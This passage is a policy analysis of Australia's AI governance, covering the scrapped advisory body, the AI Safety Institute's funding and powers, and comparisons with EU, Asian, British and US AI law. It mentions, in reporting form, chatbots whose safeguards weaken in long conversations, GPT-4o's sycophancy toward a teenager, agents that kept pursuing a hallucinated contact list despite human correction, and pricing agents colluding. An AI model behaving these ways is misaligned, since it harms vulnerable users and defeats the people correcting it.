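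The government kept a standing panel for copyright, where AI is also changing things quickly, so the speed of change is not much of a reason to do without one. In its April 2026 reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government said it was consulting creative, media and technology representatives through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which dates from 2023. That group also counts against Walsh's claim that ministers no longer wanted to hear from outsiders, as does their promise in the same reply to keep talking with business, unions and experts about AI at work. They had no equivalent for the safety of AI in general.

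### What a standing body could and could not have done

If the body had existed in 2025 and included a consumer lawyer and a computer scientist, the lawyer could have warned ministers that consumer law does not settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The computer scientist could have explained how much of a chatbot's behaviour the app company controls. They could have raised the problem without waiting for a minister to ask, and raised it again when ministers left it out of their safety priorities in July 2026.

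Civil servants can spot the same gap, and some probably have. But they work for ministers and can't easily press a point in public after a minister has rejected it. The government has since set up an AI Review Committee for higher-risk uses of AI in its own agencies. The members named by the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) include senior officials from the tax office and the public service commission. They know how agencies work, which is useful, but they are reviewing their colleagues' plans.

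Consultations let outsiders contribute, and the institutions of several members of the temporary group made their case to the Productivity Commission, so the cancellation did not silence them. But respondents see only what the government has published, have only a few weeks to answer, and answer separately. If a lawyer and an engineer disagree about what a rule would require, a civil servant has to guess who is right, whereas members of a panel can debate the point with each other.

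The AI Advisory Body's terms of reference would have determined how much of this it could do. A panel that could speak only when asked, and only in private, would have been of little use to anyone but the minister. The body would also have had no power to make OpenAI hand over its test results or make a minister follow its advice.

Walsh's experience weakens his case. If the government ignored almost all of the temporary group's advice, as he says, it could have ignored a permanent group's advice just as easily. The temporary group advised in private, which made its advice easier to ignore.

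Like the advisory body, the Productivity Commission can't compel ministers, but it has its own staff, is established by an Act of Parliament, and publishes its reports. When ministers reject its advice, the public can see what they rejected. This suggests that Walsh should care at least as much about whether a panel publishes its advice as about whether it is permanent. The comparison is imperfect, since the Commission was also telling the treasurer something he probably wanted to hear.

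The body also might not have agreed with Walsh. Members from industry might have wanted the guardrails narrowed or dropped. A divided panel might not have saved the guardrails, but it would still have been useful because ministers would have heard the strongest arguments on each side from people who had to respond to one another.

### Whether business lost its voice

Alex Hawke, then the opposition Coalition's industry spokesman, called the cancellation "a kick in the teeth" for business in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (Hawke, 2025). He said Husic had pitched the body as a key forum for business to talk to the government about regulation. He contrasted this with Ayres's view that unions should be at the "top table", and with a plan that he said would let unions help design workplace AI systems.

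The cancellation was a loss for business, which had wanted the permanent body and was meant to have a place on it. In comments to SmartCompany on the 2024 budget, Ryan Black, acting head of the Tech Council of Australia, called the body one of the "important steps" towards risk-based regulation. The Coalition had been less keen. When Husic named the temporary group, Coalition spokesman Paul Fletcher complained to Cyber Daily (2024) that after a long consultation "the best Labor can do is announce an advisory body". He also doubted that such a short-lived group could achieve much, which is at least consistent with wanting a permanent one.

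Hawke's description of business as "voiceless" is much harder to defend. Companies and their associations told the Productivity Commission why they objected to the guardrails, the Commission repeated many of their objections, and the government dropped the guardrails. Pocock made roughly the opposite complaint, telling ministers at a Senate hearing that they were "basically giving us industry lines" and should listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Ayres denied that the government's approach was light-touch, arguing that existing laws already applied to AI.

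Pocock's complaint fits the events better. Large technology companies have lobbyists and can usually get a meeting with a minister, so a guaranteed seat on the advisory body matters more to a law professor or a small charity with fewer ways to reach ministers.

### Walsh advises in public

Walsh had promised to advise in public, and Parliament soon gave him a place to do so. In August 2026 it set up the joint committee on AI, which Hastie and Violi (2026) described in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* as an opposition initiative that the government had backed.

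The committee could question AI executives in public, an advantage the AI Advisory Body would have lacked. OpenAI had much to explain after the Medicare incident, but Walsh thought the committee wasted its chance with the company's Jason Kwon. In his Guardian article of 7 October, he called it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions".

Walsh gave evidence himself on 21 October, and Brookes describes his exchange with Senator Duniam over those questions as bickering. Walsh had predicted that ministers would find public advice uncomfortable, but Duniam, whom he annoyed that day, was a member of the opposition.

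Duniam had a point, because criticism published after a hearing can't improve that hearing. But the committee's members were responsible for preparing their own questions, and an academic can judge the result without having helped them. The article may still have done some good by warning the committee, and anyone else who questions OpenAI, that experts will check how hard they try.

A standing AI Advisory Body would not necessarily have prevented the quarrel, because it was meant to serve regulators and policymakers rather than a parliamentary committee. The committee could have asked Walsh and other experts for questions before it heard from Kwon, and Walsh could have sent some without being asked.

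## The AI Safety Institute: powers, money and work

Ministers answered Walsh's complaint about the cancelled advisory body by pointing to the AI Safety Institute. The National AI Plan also depends on the institute to watch for gaps in the law. It has hired some well-qualified people and has useful partners overseas. But it has no legal powers, and its budget is about a fifteenth of the British institute's. The research projects it has announced have little to do with chatbots and teenagers.

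### From a model test to a regulator

The fullest account of the institute's design is in a briefing for Andrew Charlton, due on 23 February 2026, two days before Walsh's speech. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released it under freedom of information law. In the briefing, officials describe the institute as a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division with three functions. The first is to monitor and analyse what advanced AI can do and what harm it causes, partly by testing models. The second is to share what it learns with agencies and regulators, and track how they respond. The third is to work with experts in Australia and overseas on AI safety and governance.

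Four teams divide this work.

| Team | Main job |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Follow AI developments and spot risks and harms early |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Test advanced AI systems and study how they fail |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advise agencies and regulators, and deal with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | Handle requests and information from the rest of the public sector, and track what regulators do |

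Suppose the evaluation team finds that a new chatbot initially refuses to discuss suicide methods, but does so after a hundred messages. The engagement team would report this to the eSafety Commissioner, perhaps with the advisory team's suggestions for what the company could change. eSafety would then decide whether the company had broken an industry code, and the engagement team would record what eSafety did. If eSafety lacked the power to act, the institute could tell ministers, who would decide whether to ask parliament for a new law.

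The public would hear about the problem from somebody other than the institute. The institute offers no public advisory service, so a worried parent can't ask it whether an app is safe. Its main channel to businesses and the public is the National AI Centre, which turns its findings into guidance. When the institute released its first report, on AI agents, *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) explained it on the centre's website the same day. But Solomon was writing for organisations that use AI agents, and the centre's usual job is to encourage businesses to adopt AI, which makes it an odd choice to warn parents that a popular product is dangerous.

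### What the institute cannot do

Officials told Charlton that the institute would not enforce anything and would have "no statutory powers". In the chatbot example, the company could refuse to let the institute test a model before release, eSafety could decide that other problems were more urgent, and ministers could choose not to address the gap.

Some people may have expected the institute to have a larger role, because Information Age reported, when the government announced it in November 2025, that it would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. In the plan, released a week later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources left that job to existing regulators and had the institute support them.

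OpenAI took three months to tell the government about the Medicare incident, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026), and the institute had no power to make the company report it sooner. Albanese has since proposed a duty to report such incidents rapidly, which a new regulator would enforce.

A safety institute can also gain access to a company's work without legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute began by relying on voluntary cooperation. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. Companies presumably cooperate partly because the institute's staff can find faults that they would rather fix before launch. Australia's institute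 would need similar expertise to make cooperation worthwhile for companies.

The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists cooperation with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements that usually have no legal force. Ayres signed one with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and another with Microsoft on 23 April, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). Both agreements' official titles refer to "collaboration on AI opportunities", so safety was evidently not their only purpose. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason not to publish results that embarrass that company.

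### Whether its advice is independent

In the plan, the government promised that the institute would give existing regulators "independent advice". The institute is independent of AI companies in the sense that it has nothing to sell and does not depend on their money, but it is not independent of the government. Its staff are ordinary public servants, and its head holds the lowest of the three ranks in the senior executive service. Normally she would answer to the minister through three more senior officials: the head of her division, a deputy secretary and the department's secretary.

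The same department wrote the National AI Plan and is responsible for helping the AI industry grow. If the institute's staff concluded that existing law could not deal with companion chatbots, they would have to tell their own department that its plan had failed in an important respect. They might well do so, but the advice would go to ministers in private, and nobody outside government would know if ministers ignored it.

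In June 2026, Ayres defended the arrangement at Senate estimates, where senators question ministers and officials about spending. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Ayres had no doubts about the department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice", and compared the institute with those in Britain and Canada, which are also inside government departments. The comparison is fair, and the British case suggests that an institute inside a department can do good work. But "frank and fearless" describes how public servants should speak to their minister, and such advice doesn't ensure that regulators or the public learn what the institute found.

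Publication would help more than moving the institute out of the department. The government said in the plan that the institute would operate transparently and publish safety research. The early signs are mixed. Before releasing the February briefing, the department blacked out nearly everything under the heading on progress, citing exemptions for national security and internal deliberation. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a detailed account of how to make a model help with a cyberattack. There is much less reason to hide how a chatbot answers a distressed 14-year-old, or whether the institute is on schedule.

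### How far $29.9 million goes

The government funded the institute in its mid-year budget update in December 2025. Officials told Charlton it would get $29.8 million over four years, while Dudley-Nicholson reports $29.9 million, probably because of rounding. Either figure is about $7.5 million a year.

The institute received $3.5 million for 2025–26, when it was still recruiting, which leaves an average of $8.8 million for each of the next three years. From 2029–30 it is due to receive $7.9 million a year, about a tenth less than that average even before inflation, although Ayres told senators that the institute would get "stronger and better over time".

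As a rough guide, if the institute spent $5 million a year on staff, at $250,000 per person including overheads, it could employ 20 people, or five for each team. That would leave $2.5 million for computing, research contracts and everything else. Five good engineers can learn a lot about one model, but they could not keep up with every important release from several companies, particularly if they also had to study how people use the products.

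At the hearing, Senator David Pocock compared the institute's funding with that of its British and Canadian counterparts. According to Dudley-Nicholson, the British institute has $120 million a year and the Canadian one $50 million over five years. The British figure is about right. Britain's science department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for its institute in 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts the British allocation at about A$460 million, or A$115 million a year. The Canadian figure is in Canadian dollars, as the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) confirms, but the Canadian and Australian dollars are close enough in value that converting it makes little difference.

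Dividing by approximate populations gives the following.

| Country | Budget a year (A$) | Residents | Budget per resident (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $7.5 million | 28 million | $0.27 |
| United Kingdom | $115 million | 70 million | $1.64 |
| Canada | about $10 million | 42 million | $0.24 |
| Singapore | about $11 million | 6 million | $1.80 |

Britain therefore spends about 15 times as much as Australia in total and six times as much per resident. Singapore spends more than Australia in total, despite having less than a quarter of its population. Canada spends about the same per resident as Australia, so Pocock's comparison with Canada is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

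The Canadian figure may be out of date. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 includes $50 million for its institute. It is unclear whether this is new money or the sum announced in 2024. If it is new and covers a similar period, Canada now spends nearly twice as much per resident as Australia.

Spending per resident is a fair measure of a country's effort but a poor measure of what its institute can do, because testing a model costs as much for 28 million people as for 70 million. The gap in total spending therefore matters more than the gap per resident for an institute that wants to do its own testing. The total gap matters less if Australia can use what the British have already learned.

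Weatherall adds that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of the institute's annual budget every two or three hours. But a tester doesn't have to spend as much as a developer, just as a crash-test laboratory doesn't need a car maker's budget. The more practical problem is that OpenAI and its rivals can offer the best testers much higher salaries than the institute can.

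Kate Chaney, the independent MP behind the companion chatbot amendment, wants a far larger budget. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) argues that $100 million a year would be minor in a federal budget of $735 billion and could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. That is 13 times the present budget and more than twice the roughly $46 million a year needed to match Britain's spending per resident. Even $46 million would be hard for a new branch to spend well at once, because few people have the right skills, but a steady increase would let it hire them as it found them.

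### What it has done so far

In November 2025, officials planned for the institute to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 25 May the department still described it as "currently being established". A delay of a month or two is not unusual for a new public body that has to recruit specialists and buy secure computers.

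The institute's head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. At the estimates hearing, Pocock asked why the government had not publicly announced her appointment. The lapse was small but strange, because the institute was supposed to build public confidence.

Before the appointment, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age that the institute needed a leader who focused on frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley". Conroy's background is in defence rather than at an AI company. That may make it harder for her to persuade companies to give her access, but she has worked in a field where people take the control of autonomous machines seriously.

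In his July 2026 speech, Charlton said that the safety researcher Paul Salmon would soon join as research lead and that other staff had worked at the British institute and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He gave no headcount, but his account eases a worry reported in Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The charity Good Ancestors had polled 139 experts in AI safety and policy, and some feared that red tape would put off the best candidates.

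The agreements with Britain and Canada could partly make up for the institute's lack of money. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia and Britain aim to share information about new AI capabilities and good ways to test them, and to do joint research. The department describes similar aims for the Canadian agreement, including the exchange of testing tools. If British staff can show their Australian colleagues how to test a model for hacking skills, the Australians might save a year of trial and error. But nothing in the published summary obliges Britain to share what it learns from confidential pre-release tests, and a company might object if it did.

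Charlton also said that the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners" and had started in its first month. He named no models or companies and described no results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests were. Australia had previously taken part in joint exercises with other countries, including tests of models in different languages and tests for data leaks and fraud by AI agents. Reports on those exercises are on the institute's website.

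The institute's most substantial published work is a study of what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. The institute commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) summarises it. The researchers start from the idea that a group of agents can fail even if each one is safe alone. In one experiment they discuss, several agents shared a file system, and one hallucinated a list of contacts. Another created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The rest treated the file as proof that someone had corrupted a real list, and kept trying to recover it although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

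The researchers sort such failures by who controls the agents. A single company can inspect and correct all of its agents. Companies that share a marketplace need common rules, for instance to detect two pricing agents that have learned to raise prices together without being told to. On the open internet nobody is in charge, and one malicious agent can pose as many to build up a false reputation. For each case, the researchers list possible controls and who could apply them.

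This is useful groundwork for companies and for regulators who will soon have to deal with agents that buy and sell. It describes possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen or report on the safety of any particular company's model. It is also not entirely new, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had commissioned the same organisation to study interacting agents four months before it announced the institute. That study was *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025).

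The other project Charlton described is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. CSIRO leads it with support from the institute and British partners. The researchers are studying how people can supervise and check increasingly autonomous AI systems. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026, but in July he could only describe the aims.

### Walsh and Pocock against Ayres

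Walsh had said that Australia "desperately" needed an AI safety institute, and he responded with "Bravo!" when the government announced one. Three months later he was attacking the government's policy, but he had not changed his mind about the institute. The government had since released a plan without the guardrails and said how little money the institute would get, and it had not passed the AI law he also wanted.

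Ayres called the institute's funding a "substantial investment" and said that its abilities would grow. His second point is reasonable, because a body that is a few months old shouldn't have to match the British institute, which started more than two years earlier. The Australian institute's early hires and partnerships are sensible, and it has published a study that businesses can use.

"Substantial" is much harder to defend. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, argues that the institute has too little money for the work the government expects of it, which includes testing models, advising agencies and coordinating work across government. He also wants it to be more independent and have stronger powers to hold companies to account. The government has given enforcement to a separate regulator, which may be better because companies are more likely to speak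 openly to testers who can't fine them. There is still a case for giving the institute more money and a clearer remit.

Pocock also told Ayres that the government was out of step with Australians' concerns about AI. The surveys support his claim that Australians are concerned, but they cannot show how big a testing institute should be. His budget comparison is a better argument, at least when the comparison is with Britain.

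### Whether it can help teenagers

In his July speech, Charlton left chatbots that are unsafe for children mostly to existing regulators and presented the institute as part of the government's response to frontier risks. Wells and other ministers likewise gave the digital duty of care to the communications minister in their July 2026 list of priorities. The government would have referred questions about Walsh's main worry to eSafety.

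The institute's remit is wider than that speech suggests. The plan includes both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms to the people who use it. The institute says it will study AI's effects on families, and Weatherall reports that Conroy plans to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially harms to marginalised and vulnerable people. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher, had told Information Age that he wanted the institute's mission centred on frontier risks. With perhaps 20 people, the institute cannot work thoroughly on both frontier risks and immediate harms.

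But for chatbots, the line between immediate harms and frontier risks is not very clear. Adam Raine was using GPT-4o, one of the most advanced models of its time. Its sycophancy and the weakening of its safeguards in long conversations result partly from how OpenAI trained it, so they are upstream risks in the plan's own terms. People who test frontier models for deception are also well placed to test whether they flatter teenagers who are losing touch with their friends.

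Such a test would not be very expensive. With advice from clinicians, the evaluation team could write several hundred long conversations in which a simulated 14-year-old gradually becomes more distressed. It could run them on each major chatbot after every update and measure how often the chatbot gave dangerous information, discouraged the child from talking to his parents, or failed to offer help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a simpler version on a campaign group's budget. The institute would need to test companion apps as well as the models behind them, since app companies add their own instructions to the models.

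The institute could not learn from this how many Australian teenagers are harmed by chatbots. It would need records of what real users said and what happened to them afterwards, which the companies hold and the institute can't demand. eSafety can demand some information from companies, as it did from four companion services in 2025, but it doesn't specialise in testing models. Working together, the two bodies could test models and obtain information from companies, which would be hard for either to do alone.

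They have a practical reason to start soon. When the digital duty of care begins in late 2027, eSafety will have to judge whether a chatbot company has taken "appropriate action" to keep children safe, and companies will have an incentive to say they have. If the institute has spent the previous year testing how the main chatbots behave in long conversations, eSafety will know what the safer companies achieve and can ask the others why they do worse.

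## How Australia compares with other countries on AI law and spending

Walsh asked what makes Australia so special with regard to both AI spending and AI laws. In a press release that UNSW issued before the address, he asked how Australia would see AI's benefits "without making the sort of investments other nations are". In reports of the speech itself, his question was about laws. The two versions need separate answers because countries that spend heavily on AI often don't regulate it. Canada and Singapore, his examples of generous spending, had no general AI law when he spoke. Canada's draft law lapsed in January 2025, and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance and testing tools.

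Walsh is right that Australia's government spends little on AI, though his figures are muddled. Australia's AI law lags well behind the European Union's but compares better with that of most other countries discussed in the debate.

### What applies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the closest foreign equivalent to the mandatory guardrails. It bans some uses of AI, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and will later add duties for high-risk systems.

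The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. Two of them, harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those of children, are relevant to the 15-year-old with the companion chatbot. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of manipulation. But these bans apply only when a system distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that urged the girl to cut herself would probably be illegal, but one that flattered her until she stopped seeing her friends might not be.

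The EU AI Act's ninth ban began on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it applies not only to "nudify" apps but to any system that can foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). In the National AI Plan, the Australian government said only that it would consider restricting nudify apps.

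It is too early to say how much the bans deter companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a year after the original eight took effect, no regulator had announced any action to enforce them.

The duties on general-purpose models matter more for ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Withholding information or refusing to let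 the Commission test a model is enough to incur that fine. Australia's AI Safety Institute can only ask for such access.

Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, as the law firm CMS explains. This rule is sensible but would have done little to help the girl, who knew her boyfriend was a chatbot.

### Why Europe delayed its high-risk duties

The EU had planned to start most of its duties for high-risk AI on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

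One cause was a shortage of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

The AI Act will therefore not help a job applicant in Berlin whom a biased program ranks last until at least December 2027. It may not help her even then, because Orrick notes that systems already on the market escape the new duties unless somebody substantially modifies them. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

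The EU's delay supports the Productivity Commission's caution about the guardrails, which would also have relied on technical standards. If Australia had passed the guardrails in 2025, it might have had to postpone some of them too. But the EU kept its bans and its duties on general-purpose models, the parts most relevant to Walsh's worry about chatbots. It also strengthened enforcement by having its central AI Office oversee products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

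### Laws in Asia, Britain and the United States

Bello y Villarino and Fraser write that governments in Australia's region are passing AI laws mainly to give themselves powers to respond when they think it necessary. That describes Japan and Taiwan better than South Korea.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, label what it produces, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as hiring and healthcare. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $30,000, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

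Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the law lets ministers investigate misuse and give guidance, but not issue fines. Taiwan's legislature passed a basic AI law in December 2025 that sets out principles and instructs ministries to classify risks and revise other laws. It contains no penalties for companies.

Britain has no general AI law. Its Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content with one another. A chatbot that only talks privately to one person could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the British government said it would close that gap, at least for illegal content.

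The United States has no general federal AI law either, but several states have passed their own. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A separate California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws apply in OpenAI's home state, so California is at least as relevant to Walsh's argument as any foreign country.

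Bello y Villarino and Fraser overstate what President Donald Trump did when they say he has "prohibited" most state regulation of private AI. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so these laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

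The table leaves out the duties for frontier companies that Albanese announced in November 2026, since they are not yet law.

| Place | Binding duties on AI companies | Largest penalty | Chatbots and minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nine bans and duties for general-purpose models; high-risk duties from December 2027 | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities |
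| South Korea | Telling users about AI, labelling and risk management | 30 million won | No specific rule in the Act |
| Japan | Cooperation with government policy | None | No specific rule in the Act |
| Taiwan | None directly | None | No specific rule in the Act |
| United Kingdom | Online safety duties for some chatbots | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Services covered must protect children from harmful material |
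| United States (California) | Safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers | US$1 million per violation | Suicide procedures and reminders to take breaks |
| Australia | Online safety codes; digital duty of care from late 2027 | $49.5 million; later about $109 million or 5% of revenue | Age checks or blocks for certain material; later, limits on chatbots that foster dependence |

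When Walsh spoke, Australia was not far behind other countries on chatbots and children. Its codes were about to start, and they were more specific than anything in the Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese AI laws. Australia was well behind the EU on general duties for developers, and nothing in Australian law matched California's requirement to report serious incidents.

These comparisons don't show that a country needs AI laws to benefit from AI. The United States leads the world in building the technology without a general federal AI law, while the EU has the strictest law and lags. But this doesn't show that regulation held Europe back, since American companies were ahead long before the AI Act. Laws are better judged by whether they prevent harm, and most of these are too new to tell.

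### Canada's six times and Singapore's fifteen

Walsh said that over five years Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore fifteen times as much. Reports of his speech name no source, but the figures almost certainly come from *Unleashing growth* (2025), which the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering wrote with the consulting firm Kearney to argue for $5 billion of government investment in AI.

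ATSE added up government investments in AI announced between 2021 and 2025, including skills programmes, computing facilities, research institutes and stakes in private companies. It left out defence purchases, tax breaks, and general research grants that it could not clearly attribute to AI. It then scaled each country's total to the size of Australia's economy, which gave $1.7 billion for Canada, $4.4 billion for Singapore and $0.3 billion for Australia. Walsh's ratios of six for Canada and fifteen for Singapore follow from these rounded totals. Using Australia's unrounded total, the ratios are about five and thirteen.

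Press reports made the scaling easy to miss. Dudley-Nicholson's *Invest or lose* presented the scaled figures as the sums each government had invested. Singapore announced about four times as many dollars as Australia, but UNSW added that Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population, which suggests that it spent fifteen times as many dollars on far fewer people.

| Country | Announced, 2021–25 | Scaled to Australia's economy | Per resident |
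|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $346 million | $346 million | $12 |
| Canada | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $52 |
| Singapore | $1.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $230 |

Canada announced about four times as much spending per resident as Australia, and Singapore about nineteen times as much. Walsh's figure for Singapore is therefore much too high for total spending and somewhat too low for spending per person.

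The totals are also rough because they include promises as well as spending. The whole Canadian sum comes from a computing package announced in 2024, which may take years to spend. ATSE counted $91.5 million from Australian states but listed no money from Canadian provinces. It also omitted some earlier Canadian federal programmes, so the gap between the two countries may be larger than these totals indicate.

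The government's own count is higher, at more than $460 million in existing funding for AI and related initiatives, according to Austrade's *Australia launches National AI Plan to build a world-class AI industry*. That is about $16 per resident, still less than a third of the Canadian figure. Science & Technology Australia's *Australia must invest in sovereign AI capability to seize this moment* (2025) called the Australian funding a "drop in the ocean". Walsh's colleague Sue Keay, who directs UNSW's AI Institute, complained in ChannelNews' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?* that the plan contained "zero new dollars". A small exception is the AI Safety Institute, which the government funded two weeks later.

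The gap in private investment is narrower. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* reports that Canada attracted about three times as much venture capital for AI as Australia between 2012 and 2024, or a little over twice as much per resident.

### Whether more money would bring more benefit

On Walsh's question about investment, ATSE's economic model surprisingly suggests that Australia would get about four-fifths of the benefit of AI without more government spending, even though the model was built to support that spending. ATSE estimated that AI could add up to $235 billion to Australia's GDP in 2034 if the government invested another $5 billion. According to Dudley-Nicholson, it could add up to $190 billion at current levels of investment. (Her article gives the amounts in millions, but ATSE's figures are in billions.) The small difference makes sense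 because ATSE expects most of the gain to come from ordinary businesses using AI, which they can buy from overseas.

The remaining $45 billion would still be an excellent return on $5 billion, if the estimate is right. Much of the estimate depends on assumptions that ATSE says still need testing, such as that each trained worker will help two others adopt AI.

A separate argument for building AI at home is that a country that buys all its AI depends on foreign companies. Keay rejects the idea that Australia is too small to do otherwise. ATSE points to Switzerland, which trained an open model on a supercomputer costing about $70 million a year. ATSE compares that model with GPT-4o, so it is far behind the models people use now. It could help hospitals or government agencies that want control over their data. But few teenagers would switch from ChatGPT to it, so this kind of investment would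 do little about the harms Walsh described.

### Whether Australia should double its research spending

Walsh also wanted more money for research of every kind. According to UNSW, he said that Australia's spending on research and development was at "a historic low of just 1.68%" of GDP and needed to double to match other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Walsh's figure of 1.68 per cent was slightly out of date but close. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Research and Experimental Development, Businesses, Australia* (2025) gives 1.69 per cent for 2023–24, up from 1.66 per cent two years before. "Historic low" is an exaggeration, since IndexMundi's *Australia*, which uses United Nations data, gives 1.52 per cent for 1998. But spending has fallen a long way from its peak of about 2.25 per cent in 2008–09, reported in Capital Brief's *Australia's R&D investment in AI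 more than doubled from FY22-24*.

Doubling Australia's R&D spending from 1.68 to 3.36 per cent of GDP would overshoot the target of the OECD average, which was 2.7 per cent in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Australia would need to raise its spending by about 60 per cent to reach that average. The Australian Academy of Science's *National productivity won’t be boosted with flatlining business investment in R&D* puts the shortfall at about $27 billion a year, whereas doubling would cost about $45 billion.

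The government also could not close the gap just by giving universities more money. The academy calculates that Australian businesses alone spend $28.8 billion a year less on research than the OECD average, which is slightly more than the entire shortfall. It has proposed a levy on large companies that do no research. Business spending on AI research, however, grew by 143 per cent in two years to $668 million in 2023–24, nearly twice what ATSE counted from Australian governments over five years.

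### How much leverage Australia has

A common reply to Walsh is that Australia is too small to tell AI companies what to do. Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who want stronger regulation, concede that Australia has "limited regulatory clout" because it matters much less in AI than in mining. Australia accounts for about 1.6 per cent of the world's economy, according to ATSE. A company that found an Australian rule too expensive could leave without losing much revenue.

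Companies have threatened this before. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a law that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government softened the law, and then signed deals with several publishers. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news there and did not back down as quickly. A small country can win such a dispute but isn't guaranteed to.

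A company like OpenAI is unlikely to leave a rich country to avoid rules that cost little to follow, such as checking ages, showing a crisis line or reporting a serious incident. Retraining a model for Australia alone would cost more, so a rule that required it would be more likely to drive companies away. The American government may also object, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

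Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thinks Australia has more leverage than its size suggests. In July 2026 he argued that AI companies need the country's land and energy for data centres, so "we can set the terms", provided Australia does so before they build. This is a good argument for rules on power and water, but a weaker one for rules on chatbots, because a company can serve Australian teenagers from a data centre in another country. Albanese also said he was serious about attracting investment from frontier AI companies, and a government that wants their money may be reluctant to threaten them.

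After talking about where data centres go and how much power and water they use, he added that Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single national framework. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, calls this overstated because the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. That correction would be fair if he had meant AI in general rather than data centres.

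Another reply is that Australians can benefit from other countries' laws without passing their own. The EU's law covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. If European testing leads OpenAI to train a model that is safer in long conversations, Australians will probably get the same model, just as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors applied everywhere.

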